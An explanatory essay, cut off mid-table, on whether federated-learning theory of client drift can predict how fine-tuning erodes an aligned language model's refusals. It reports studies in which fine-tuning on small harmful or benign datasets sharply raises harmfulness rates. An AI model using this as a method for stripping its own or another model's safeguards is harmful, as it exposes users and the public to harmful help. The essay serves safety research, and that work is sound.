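# Can federated learning theory predict when fine-tuning erodes a model's safety?

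## What happens to safety when an aligned model is fine-tuned, and what is client drift?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or style. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. Later fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour, even when the new examples are harmless and nobody wants a less safe model. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. Its theorists have long studied a problem that looks similar, called client drift, in which a model that trains for many steps on one participant's data moves away from what suits the others. If the two problems are alike in the right respects, federated theory might help predict when fine-tuning will weaken a model's safety, and some of its remedies might carry over.

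### Safety training, refusal and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Pretraining sets these weights using billions of tokens (words and pieces of words). The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably give helpful answers or refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to do both in post-training. The two most common methods, according to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, are instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. The weights at the end of post-training are called the aligned checkpoint.

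Fine-tuning starts from the aligned checkpoint. The user supplies prompts and the responses they want, and training shifts the weights to make those responses more probable given the prompts. The objective has no term for refusals. If a bank trains a model on its customer letters, for example, the training doesn't reward the model for helping with fraud or for continuing to refuse.

Users can fine-tune a model in two ways. They can download an open-weight model and train it on their own or rented machines, or they can upload a dataset to a closed model's vendor, which trains the model and hosts the result without releasing the weights. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) argued that such fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

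OpenAI has since begun withdrawing its fine-tuning service, but developers still have plenty of other ways to fine-tune a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026. From January 6, 2027, active customers will also be unable to start new jobs, though their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. Google still offers fine-tuning for a closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and explains the process in its tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. For open weights, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines made its training service, Tinker, generally available in December 2025. According to the company's *Tinker* post, anyone who signs up can fine-tune the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Thinking Machines has since released its own open-weight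 model, Inkling. It concedes that Inkling is not the strongest model available but, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, recommends it as a base for customisation.

### How researchers measure the loss of safety

To find out whether refusals have survived, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge, nearly always another language model, label each response. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing:

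attack success rate = (harmful requests whose responses the judge labels unsafe) ÷ (all harmful requests in the test)

The word "attack" comes from security research, but benign fine-tuning, where the data contain no harmful content, need not involve an attacker.

Qi and colleagues wrote a widely used test set, known as HEx-PHI, of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. In the original work, GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the percentage of responses that scored 5. Later studies often keep the requests but change the judge or the cut-off, so percentages from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

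Results vary even within one study. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on ordinary instruction data, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then measured how often the models complied with the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount could depend on the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 after the same training on the same data.

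Whether fine-tuning appears to erode safety also depends on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a largely overlapping team, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge flagged many of those letters as unsafe. A model can also comply with an unsafe request in a harmless way, which counts as a failure if the test measures refusals but not if it measures harmful content. In several runs, benign fine-tuning left the model no more harmful than before, or less harmful.

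A gap of a few points between two methods may therefore mean very little. The larger effects researchers have reported are much harder to explain by the choice of seed.

### What ordinary data did to refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on a surprisingly small number of explicitly harmful examples, just one hundred, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. The more troubling experiment used data that many developers would have considered safe: Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a collection for training models to discuss images. One pass through the data raised the harmfulness rate in every combination of model and dataset they tried.

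| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model has different starting rates because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training on each dataset, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

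Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. In all the benign runs, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were complied with more readily than other harmful requests. The paper offers two possible explanations but doesn't choose between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training on one weakens the other.

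They also tried the obvious remedy of mixing refusals back into the user's data. GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 19.7% with 500 safety examples added to Alpaca and at 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 31.8% with none. Both results are improvements, but they are still far above the 5.5% the model started at.

The harm from fine-tuning seems to depend on how far the new answers lie from what the model would have written anyway. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had generated itself, then trained it on those. Harmfulness ended up much lower than after training on the human-written answers, and only slightly above the starting point. This counts against the idea that any further training does the harm, whatever the data.

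The effect persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They updated all the weights and went through the examples five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 training steps. The figure is an average over two seeds, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Under the same training, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from a different developer, rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

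This is probably towards the severe end of what an ordinary user would see. The learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for their main Llama-2 runs, and the batches were much smaller. The model also lost general ability, dropping from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The collapse also depends on updating every weight. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%. Still, 25 steps on text that a reader would find harmless undid most of the refusal behaviour of a widely used model.

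### Gradient descent, clients and FedAvg

Training needs a measure of error. The loss, f(w), is a number that is high when a model with weights w does badly on a given set of examples and low when it does well. For a language model it is usually the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired response. The gradient of the loss, ∇f(w), is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, again and again:

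w ← w − η ∇f(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, because computing the gradient on all of them would take too long.

Federated learning spreads this procedure over many machines. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, proposed a scheme with mobile phones in mind. Phones hold text and photographs that would improve a model, but their owners may not want to upload them. In this scheme, each phone is a client and keeps its data. In each round, a central server sends the current weights to a selection of clients, each client trains on its own examples and returns an update, and the server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data.

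If every client takes exactly one step using all its data, the average of the new weights equals the old weights minus η times the average gradient. This is the same as one ordinary step of gradient descent on all the clients' data. Training this way takes many rounds of communication, and phones upload slowly even though they compute quickly. FedAvg (federated averaging) therefore lets each client take many local steps before it sends its weights back. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

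However, the equivalence with ordinary gradient descent fails from the second local step onwards, because each client then computes its gradient at different weights. This matters because one person's messages are not a fair sample of everyone's; it would hardly matter if every phone held similar data. McMahan and colleagues explicitly allow for a client whose loss is an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

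### Two clients with different optima

The term "client drift" comes from *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with two clients that start from the same weights and take three local steps each. Each step brings a client closer to its own optimum, the weights at which its own loss is lowest. The server then averages the two clients' final weights, which moves the shared model towards the midpoint of the two optima. That midpoint generally differs from the weights that minimise the average loss.

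Client drift can occur even in a model with a single weight. In this example, the first client's loss is 2w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the second client's is ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. The first loss is steeper, so the average of the two is lowest at w = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one local step per round, FedAvg settles at this minimum. With three local steps it settles at about 2.6, and with ten at about 4.0. As the number of local steps grows, it approaches 5, the midpoint between the two clients' minima, where the average loss is about 56% above its lowest value. This happens even though no client makes an error and each local step lowers the loss of the client that takes it.

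Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift can slow FedAvg down even without sampling noise, when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all its data. Shorter steps reduce the drift but also slow down learning. How large the effect can get depends on how much the clients' gradients differ, and federated theory has formal measures of this difference.

### Fine-tuning as a long run on one client

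The analogy with safety treats the safety examples as one client's data and the user's examples as another's. Safety training has brought the shared model to a point that suits the safety client. Fine-tuning then amounts to a long run of local steps on the user client, during which the safety client contributes no gradients and no server averages its weights back in. In the one-weight example, let the first client hold the safety data and let training start at its optimum, w = 0. If only the second client trains, one step takes the weight to 1 and the safety loss from 0 to 2. After three steps the weight is about 2.7 and the safety loss about 15, and after ten steps they are about 6.5 and 85. The user's loss falls the whole time, so training looks successful to a user who watches only that number. Mixing refusals into the user's data, as Qi and colleagues did, corresponds to including the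 safety client's gradients at some of the steps. The example does not show how far the analogy holds for real models.

Some notation makes the comparison precise. Let w_0 be the weights of the aligned checkpoint. The safety loss f_S(w) is the average training loss on safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests, and the user loss f_U(w) is the same average on the user's examples. Their gradients at the aligned checkpoint are g_S = ∇f_S(w_0) and g_U = ∇f_U(w_0). The last symbol, H_S, stands for the Hessian of the safety loss at w_0, a table of second derivatives that describes curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes of f_S change as the weights move in each direction. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount d, then

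f_S(w_0 + d) ≈ f_S(w_0) + g_S · d + ½ dᵀ H_S d

The middle term on the right is the effect of slope, and the last term is the effect of curvature. The first step of fine-tuning is d = −η g_U, which makes the slope term −η (g_S · g_U). When the inner product g_S · g_U is negative, the slope term is positive, and the step that helps the user also raises the safety loss, which is called gradient conflict. The one-weight example has no conflict at the start, because w_0 minimizes the safety loss and g_S is therefore zero. All the damage in that example comes from curvature, with H_S = 4.

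Safety erosion can mean a rise in the safety loss f_S or a rise in harmful answers, and one can rise without the other. The safety loss is smooth and can be approximated by the formula above, whereas the attack success rate depends on complete responses and on a judge.

Federated theory might help predict the loss of safety, correct it, or both. Prediction means computing something before or early in fine-tuning, from quantities such as g_S, g_U and H_S, that separates the datasets that will erode refusals from those that won't. Correction means changing the training, using methods that federated researchers devised against drift, so that the model learns the user's task and still refuses harmful requests. A correction could work on every dataset even if no one could tell which of them needed it, and a reliable prediction could leave us with no remedy except not training on the data.

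## How does federated learning theory measure disagreement between clients?

Federated learning theory has several measures of how much clients differ, and two clients can be far apart by one measure and identical by another. Theorists have changed their minds about which measure matters for FedAvg, partly because the algorithm works better in practice than earlier bounds suggested.

Each of the N clients has a loss f_i(w), and f(w) is the average of these losses. The shared optimum, w*, is the point where f(w) is lowest. In the one-weight example above, the clients' losses are 2w² and ½(w − 10)², so w* = 2.

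### Comparing gradients

The simplest comparison subtracts the average gradient from each client's gradient at the same weights. Uniform gradient dissimilarity, written ζ (zeta), is the smallest number for which

(1/N) Σ ‖∇f_i(w) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ ζ² for every w

where ‖v‖ stands for the length of a vector v. If ζ is zero, all clients have the same gradient everywhere, and their losses differ at most by a constant. The condition is strict because it covers every possible w, including weights that no training run would ever reach.

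Karimireddy and colleagues work with a looser condition that has two constants, G and B:

(1/N) Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇f(w)‖² for every w

The left-hand side is the average squared length of the clients' gradients. B, which is at least 1, allows those gradients to grow in proportion to the average gradient. G allows for the gradients that remain when the average gradient is zero. In the one-weight example, the clients' gradients at w = 2 are 8 and −8. They average to zero, so the B term is zero and G must be at least 8. G = 10 and B² = 2 satisfy the condition at every w. With B = 1, the condition reduces to uniform dissimilarity and G equals ζ.

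The analysis of FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises movement away from the shared weights, uses a relative measure that keeps B and sets G to zero. The analysis then assumes that the clients' gradients are no larger than a fixed multiple of the average gradient, set by B. At the shared optimum the average gradient is zero, so every client's gradient must be zero too. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), one set of weights is therefore optimal for every client. In the one-weight example, no value of B satisfies the bound on the gradients.

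Another option is to compare gradients only at the shared optimum:

ζ_*² = (1/N) Σ ‖∇f_i(w*)‖²

ζ_* measures how strongly each client's own training would move the model away from w* once FedAvg had reached it. It is 8 in the one-weight example. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) interprets it as a measure of how good the average solution is for any individual client. (Local SGD is another name for FedAvg.) If ζ_* is zero, w* suits every client, but the clients can still be very different elsewhere. For example, one might have a steep loss and another a shallow one around the same lowest point.

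### How dissimilarity enters the FedAvg bound

Karimireddy and colleagues used G and B to bound the number of rounds that FedAvg needs. The version for strongly convex losses is the easiest to read. It assumes that the curvature of every client's loss is at least μ and at most β in every direction. In each round, S of the N clients take part and each takes K local steps. Their gradients come from random batches of data and have a noise variance of at most σ². To bring f within ε of its minimum on average, FedAvg then needs about this many rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms:

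R ≈ σ²/(μKSε) + (1 − S/N) G²/(μSε) + √β G/(μ√ε) + B²β/μ

- **σ²/(μKSε)** is the cost of noisy gradients. More local steps and more clients average the noise away, which is why K and S are in the denominator.
- **(1 − S/N) G²/(μSε)** is the cost of using only some of the clients in each round. If clients differ, a sample of them gives a skewed picture of the whole. The term disappears when everyone takes part.
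- **√β G/(μ√ε)** is the cost of client drift. It remains even with exact gradients and full participation. Cutting the target error to a quarter doubles this term, and extra local steps do nothing to reduce it.
- **B²β/μ** is what remains when G is zero and the gradients are exact. Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss needs about β/μ rounds, so B² acts as a multiplier on that figure.

With exact gradients and full participation, only the drift term and the B² term remain. Their sum is at least the β/μ rounds of ordinary gradient descent, so under this bound the extra local steps don't reduce the number of rounds.

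The theorem also requires the local learning rate to be at most 1/(6(1 + B²)βKη_g), where η_g is the server's step size. Doubling the number of local steps, K, halves this limit. The guarantee therefore covers only small movements away from the shared weights, however many steps a client takes.

An upper bound might simply be too cautious, so Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any positive G and μ, they constructed clients with strongly convex losses for which FedAvg, with two or more local steps, still has an error of at least the order of

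G²/(μR²)

after R rounds. This holds with exact gradients and every client taking part. Doubling the number of rounds cuts this floor only to a quarter, whereas gradient descent reduces its error by a constant factor in every single round. If we set the floor equal to ε and solve for R, we get G/√(με), which depends on G and ε in the same way as the drift term above. No better proof could remove that term for all clients with a given G. But the lower bound describes a worst case, and other clients with the same G may be easy to train together.

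Their experiments fit the theory when the data were very uneven. They divided EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, among 100 clients and counted the rounds until a simple classifier reached 50% accuracy. When they sorted the data so that each client held only a few kinds of character, going from one pass through the local data per round to ten increased the rounds FedAvg needed from 258 to 711. When they shuffled the data, the same change reduced the rounds from 83 to 6.

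### Large dissimilarity that does no harm

Few real groups of clients have data divided by label. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that FedAvg performs very well on many realistic federated tasks, and that methods designed to correct drift often do no better. They argued that gradient dissimilarity is a poor measure of how much trouble differences between clients cause, and constructed a problem to demonstrate this.

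The problem is linear regression. Each client has n examples, each with an input vector x and a label

y = w* · x + noise

The inputs can differ greatly between clients, but all clients share the same true weights w* and noise distribution. Each client trains on its own squared error, so its loss is a quadratic with curvature A_i, the average of x xᵀ over its examples. The gradient of this loss at w* is −b_i, where b_i is the average of the noise times the input. Because each client has only a few examples, b_i is generally not zero and the client's own optimum differs slightly from w*. If the noise is very large, so are these gradients, and ζ, G and ζ_* can be arbitrarily large. The bound in the previous section would then predict extremely slow training.

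In fact training is fast. The noise is independent of the inputs, so the clients' errors point in unrelated directions and cancel when the server averages them. In the limit of infinitely many clients, and with exact gradients,

w_R − w* = [average of (I − ηA_i)^K]^R (w_0 − w*)

where w_R is the shared model after R rounds, w_0 here is the starting point and I is the identity matrix. The b_i have dropped out. If the learning rate is small enough, the bracket shrinks the error by a constant factor or better in every round, and more local steps shrink it faster. Local steps help here no matter how large the gradient dissimilarity is.

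The older proofs missed this because they replaced the length of the average drift with the average length of the drifts. If one client drifts ten units to the left and another ten to the right, the average length is ten but the average drift is zero. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring the average itself. Start every client at w*, let each take K local steps with exact gradients, and call the result for client i w_i,K. The average drift at optimum is then

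ρ = ‖(1/N) Σ (w* − w_i,K)‖ / (ηK)

In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, three local steps take the clients from 2 to about 0.43 and 4.17. Their average is 2.3, so the shared model has moved by 0.3 and ρ is 1. With a single local step, the clients' moves cancel, so ρ is zero.

For strongly convex clients with exact gradients, Wang and colleagues proved that the squared distance to w* is at most the sum of a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds and a term proportional to ρ². The bound doesn't depend on gradient dissimilarity. If ρ is zero, FedAvg converges as fast with different clients as with identical ones. Otherwise, the bound includes an error that more rounds don't remove.

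They then measured ρ on two realistic datasets: handwriting sorted by writer, and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the task was to predict the next word. In both, ρ stayed close to zero as the number of local steps grew. They also checked several points during a FedAvg run on the handwriting data. After 50 and 100 rounds, the bound that ignores cancellation was about ten times larger than the average drift it was supposed to estimate.

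This is good evidence that gradient dissimilarity can overstate the problem, but the cancellation requires many clients. In the regression problem with N clients, ρ is of order 1/√(nN), while the dissimilarity is of order 1/√n. This makes ρ about ten times smaller than the dissimilarity with a hundred clients, but only about 1.4 times smaller with two. The clients in this problem also agree on the correct label for any input, apart from random noise. With only two clients, one with safety data and one with user data, there is no such reason to expect their errors to cancel.

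### Comparing curvature

If the two clients' losses are ½w² and ½(w − 10)², which have the same curvature, their gradients differ by 10 at every w. FedAvg still converges to the shared optimum, w* = 5, with any number of local steps, because each step moves both clients the same fraction of the way to their own optima. This is true however far apart the two optima are. In the original example, the client with the steeper loss gets most of the way to its optimum within a few steps and then nearly stops, while the client with the flatter loss keeps moving. The average therefore ends up too close to the flatter client's optimum.

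Hessian dissimilarity measures this difference in curvature. Karimireddy and colleagues define it as the smallest δ for which

‖∇²f_i(w) − ∇²f(w)‖ ≤ δ for every client i and every w

Here ∇²f_i is the Hessian of client i's loss, and the norm measures the difference in curvature along the direction where it is largest. Other papers call this second-order heterogeneity and write it as τ. Some of them compare pairs of clients rather than each client with the average, which changes the number by at most a factor of two. In the original one-weight example, the curvatures are 4 and 1 and their average is 2.5, so δ is 1.5 and the pairwise τ is 3.

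Either δ or G can be small without the other being small. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that, for quadratic losses and exact gradients, their drift-corrected variant of FedAvg gains little from more than about β/δ local steps per round, so δ limits how many local steps are worth taking.

In 2024, Patel and colleagues showed that uniform gradient dissimilarity rules out clients whose losses are quadratic with different curvatures, because no finite ζ then works for all weights. In the original example, the gap between either client's gradient and the average is |1.5w + 5|, which exceeds any limit as w grows. Clients with quadratic losses can satisfy the assumption only if their curvatures are identical. Their gradients then differ only by constants, and a single exchange of exact gradients at the start of training could correct for that. Earlier proofs that FedAvg beats simpler methods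 under this assumption covered clients that were already almost the same.

A bound on a limited region is more useful. Patel and colleagues proved that within a distance r of the shared optimum, the gap between a client's gradient and the average is at most

ζ_* + τr

So the clients' gradients disagree partly because their optima differ and partly because their curvatures differ. The difference in curvature matters more the further the weights are from w*. In the original example, the gap between the gradients at a distance r to the right of w* = 2 is 8 + 1.5r.

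Neither ζ_* nor ρ is enough without some control of curvature. Patel and colleagues give an example with two weights, in which one client's loss depends only on the first weight and the other's only on the second. Both losses are lowest at the same w*, so ζ_* and ρ are both zero. Each client can train its own weight to the optimum but leaves the other unchanged, so averaging halves every move. Even with unlimited local steps, the shared model covers only half the remaining distance to w* each round. Doubling the averaged update at the server would fix this case in one round. However, Patel and colleagues also construct clients with a common optimum for which, whatever the step sizes, the error after R rounds is at least of order βD²/R, where D is the distance from the starting point to w*.

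This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that every client's loss curves upwards in every direction. In Patel and colleagues' construction, each client's loss is flat in some direction, so the client's data don't determine how far to move in that direction.

The table compares the measures on three pairs of one-weight clients, with a learning rate of 0.1 and three local steps.

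| | 2w² and ½(w − 10)² | ½w² and ½(w − 10)² | 2w² and ½w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gradient dissimilarity, ζ | no finite value | 5 | no finite value |
| Relative measure B, with G = 0 | no finite value | no finite value | 1.17 |
| Dissimilarity at the shared optimum, ζ_* | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Hessian dissimilarity, δ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average drift at optimum, ρ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared optimum | 5/2.5 = 2 | 5 | 0 |
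| Where FedAvg settles | 2.6 | 5 | 0 |

FedAvg settles in the wrong place only for the pair with both different optima and different curvatures. More generally, Patel and colleagues proved that for strongly convex quadratics, the distance between w* and the point where FedAvg settles is at most a small multiple of τ/μ times the typical distance from the clients' optima to w*. If either factor is zero, FedAvg settles at w*. The bound can be loose: for the first pair in the table, it allows the midpoint of the two optima to be 17.5 from w*, but the actual distance is 3.

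They again use linear regression to explain what the two factors mean for data. The curvature of a squared error depends only on the inputs, so τ is large when clients have different kinds of input. The distance between optima is large when clients have different correct answers for the same input. FedAvg can therefore cope when clients differ in only one of these ways, but it can go wrong when they differ in both.

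### What the 2025 and 2026 papers prove

FedAvg is usually compared with mini-batch SGD (stochastic gradient descent), in which each client computes K gradients per round, all at the same shared weights, and the server averages them. This avoids drift, but the model takes only one step per round. Luo, Stich and colleagues (2025) noted in *Revisiting LocalSGD and SCAFFOLD* that it had been hard to prove any advantage over this simpler method, and that existing analyses often relied on strong assumptions.

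In the doctoral thesis *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, Patel (2025) concludes that small second-order heterogeneity, meaning little difference in curvature between clients' losses, is both necessary and sufficient for methods with local steps to beat methods without them. The thesis draws this conclusion for convex and non-convex losses, but its non-convex theorems concern a different algorithm from FedAvg, one that adds a correction for noise and drift to the local steps. The results for FedAvg assume convexity, and the strongest assume strong convexity.

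Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, removed the need for strong convexity. They assume that every client's loss is convex and has curvature of at most β, and that ζ_* and τ are finite. They do not assume a uniform bound on gradient dissimilarity. With exact gradients, the error of FedAvg after R rounds is then at most of the order of

βD²/(KR) + (βτ²)^(1/3) D²/R^(2/3) + (βζ_*²D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3)

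where D bounds the distance from the starting point to w*. The corresponding error for mini-batch SGD is of order βD²/R. Only the first part of the FedAvg bound improves with more local steps. FedAvg comes out ahead if it takes many local steps, τ is below about β/√R, and ζ_* is below about βD/√R. Over 100 rounds, for example, the clients' curvatures can differ by up to roughly a tenth of the maximum curvature. Over 10,000 rounds the limit is roughly a hundredth, because drift matters more as the remaining error gets smaller.

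The proof follows the path that training takes, so the gradients don't need to be similar everywhere. Drift depends on how much the gradients disagree along that path. This disagreement is at most ζ_* plus τ times the distance from w*, and that distance is in turn limited by the drift. With a small enough learning rate, these bounds together limit the drift, the disagreement and the distance.

The same paper has a nearly matching lower bound, and one of the examples behind it shows a limit of comparing curvature. Two clients have losses with the same curvature wherever it exists, so τ is zero, but that curvature suddenly doubles as the weight passes zero. One client has an added slope to the left and the other an added slope to the right. They start at the same weight, but local training takes them to opposite sides of zero, where the curvatures differ and their moves no longer cancel. Patel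 and colleagues don't know whether the sudden change is essential to the example. A gap also remains between their upper and lower bounds for some combinations of τ and ζ_*, and they conjecture that the upper bounds are correct.

Language models' losses are not convex, so the 2026 rates don't apply to them directly. The bound by Karimireddy and colleagues has a non-convex version, but it depends on G and B at every possible set of weights, which nobody could measure for a model with billions of weights.

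### Convergence is not the same as harm to one client

All these constants were designed for analysing how many rounds FedAvg needs to minimise the average loss f, and how far from the minimum the algorithm might settle. They don't bound what happens to any one client, whose loss can rise while the average falls.

The clients with losses ½w² and ½(w − 10)² are close to ideal for FedAvg. Their Hessian dissimilarity and average drift are both zero, and the shared model converges to w* = 5 without error. By the theory's standards this is a complete success, but if training starts at w = 0, the first client's loss rises from 0 to 12.5. If only the second client trained, the first client's loss would rise to 50, and both measures would still be zero.

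FedAvg can also be slow when clients can't harm each other. In the two-weight example from the 2024 paper by Patel and colleagues, it is slow because each client trains only one of the weights. A client's training never changes the weight that the other client's loss depends on, so it can't harm the other client.

The measures that refer to the shared optimum, w*, come closest to describing the harm to individual clients. Patel uses the distance between each client's own optimum and w*, and notes that unless this distance is limited, some clients may not benefit from collaborating at all. The distance can be large. In one example from Patel's thesis, two clients have their optima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but the average of their losses is lowest at (−⅓, ⅓). Each client would set the second weight to zero if it trained alone, but the shared optimum sets it to ⅓. Wang and colleagues suggest that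 when the average drift at optimum is very large, users may be better off training separate models than looking for a better way to train a shared one.

Predicting safety erosion means predicting f_S(w) − f_S(w_0), the rise in the safety client's loss after training on the user's data. This rise depends on where training starts and the direction in which it moves the weights, but a bound on how quickly the average loss converges includes neither.

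## Can safety data and user data be treated as two clients?

Fine-tuning starts at the aligned checkpoint w_0 and follows the user's gradients. From this starting point and direction, we can estimate the rise in the safety loss and compare the estimate with the federated measures. The derivation below and the two-weight example after it are original, but they need only standard calculus. Researchers in continual learning, which studies models that learn one task after another, have long used similar expansions.

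### The safety loss after K user steps

Suppose fine-tuning takes K steps of gradient descent on the user loss, each with learning rate η. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_U. At the new weights the user gradient is slightly different, because the user loss has curvature of its own. Let H_U be the Hessian of f_U at w_0. After k steps the weights have moved by about −kηg_U, so the next gradient is about g_U − kηH_U g_U. Adding up all K steps gives a total movement of

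d ≈ −Kη g_U + ½K(K − 1)η² H_U g_U

If the steps are small and numerous, only the product t = Kη matters, and this becomes

d ≈ −t g_U + ½t² H_U g_U

We can now put d into the earlier expansion of the safety loss. Keeping terms up to t²,

f_S(w_0 + d) − f_S(w_0) ≈ −t (g_S · g_U) + ½t² (g_Uᵀ H_S g_U + g_Sᵀ H_U g_U)

The first term, which is positive when the gradients conflict, grows in proportion to the amount of training. In the second term, g_Uᵀ H_S g_U measures how sharply the safety loss curves in the direction the user's data push the weights. If the safety loss curves upwards in that direction, this part raises the loss even when the gradients don't conflict. The remaining part, g_Sᵀ H_U g_U, disappears when g_S is zero.

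The formula for d assumes plain gradient descent with exact gradients. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so even the first step does not follow −g_U. The expansion in terms of d still holds, but d has to come from the optimiser's actual steps.

### What the federated measures become at the aligned checkpoint

With one safety client and one user client, the average gradient at w_0 is ½(g_S + g_U). Each client's gradient differs from it by half of g_U − g_S, in opposite directions. The gradient dissimilarity at w_0 is therefore

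½‖½(g_S − g_U)‖² + ½‖½(g_U − g_S)‖² = ¼‖g_U − g_S‖²

Multiplying out the square gives ¼‖g_U‖² + ¼‖g_S‖² − ½(g_S · g_U). This includes the inner product, so conflict between the gradients increases dissimilarity. But a long user gradient also increases it, whichever way it points.

Now suppose that safety training fully succeeded, so that w_0 minimises f_S. Then g_S is zero, and the federated measures lose almost all their information about the user's data. Gradient dissimilarity shrinks to ¼‖g_U‖², which depends only on the length of the user gradient. The relative measure B² divides the average squared length of the clients' gradients, now ½‖g_U‖², by the squared length of their average, now ¼‖g_U‖², so it equals 2 for every user dataset. Cosine similarity, a common test for gradient conflict, divides the inner product by the two lengths, so it becomes zero divided by zero.

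The slope term in the expansion also vanishes, leaving a rise of about ½t² g_Uᵀ H_S g_U. Dissimilarity can still put a ceiling on the rise. Let β be the largest curvature of the safety loss in any direction. If the user loss is convex, its gradient never gets longer during training with small steps, so the weights move no further than t‖g_U‖. It follows that

f_S(w_0 + d) − f_S(w_0) ≤ ½βt²‖g_U‖² = 2βt² × ¼‖g_U‖²

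A small dissimilarity would therefore be reassuring to someone who knew β, but if the dissimilarity is large, the damage could be anywhere from zero to the upper bound.

Some evidence suggests that the length of the gradient alone helps predict how much safety a model loses. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen in different ways. The model answered 2.1% of harmful requests before training. After training on the examples with the longest gradients, it answered 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for examples whose gradients were close to the median length. This fits the formula, in which doubling the gradient's length quadruples the damage if its direction stays the same. But they selected examples by their individual gradients, which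 can be long and still largely cancel in the dataset's average, g_U. The examples with long gradients also tended to have terse answers, such as a category label, where the aligned model would have written at length.

### Three user datasets that look the same

Take a model with two weights, x and y, which starts at x = y = 0. Its safety loss is

f_S = ½(100x² + y²)

This is lowest at the starting point, so g_S is zero. The loss rises a hundred times faster along the x axis than along the y axis, so H_S is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. Three users bring different datasets:

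- **Dataset A** has the loss ½x² + ½(y − 1)². Training moves the weights straight along the flat axis.
- **Dataset B** has the loss ½(x − 1)² + ½y². Training moves the weights straight along the sharp axis.
- **Dataset C** has the same loss as A plus ½xy. Training starts off in the same direction as for A, but as y grows, the extra term starts to push x below zero.

The user gradient starts with length 1 in every case. The table shows how the safety loss changes under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

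| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial direction of descent, −g_U | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
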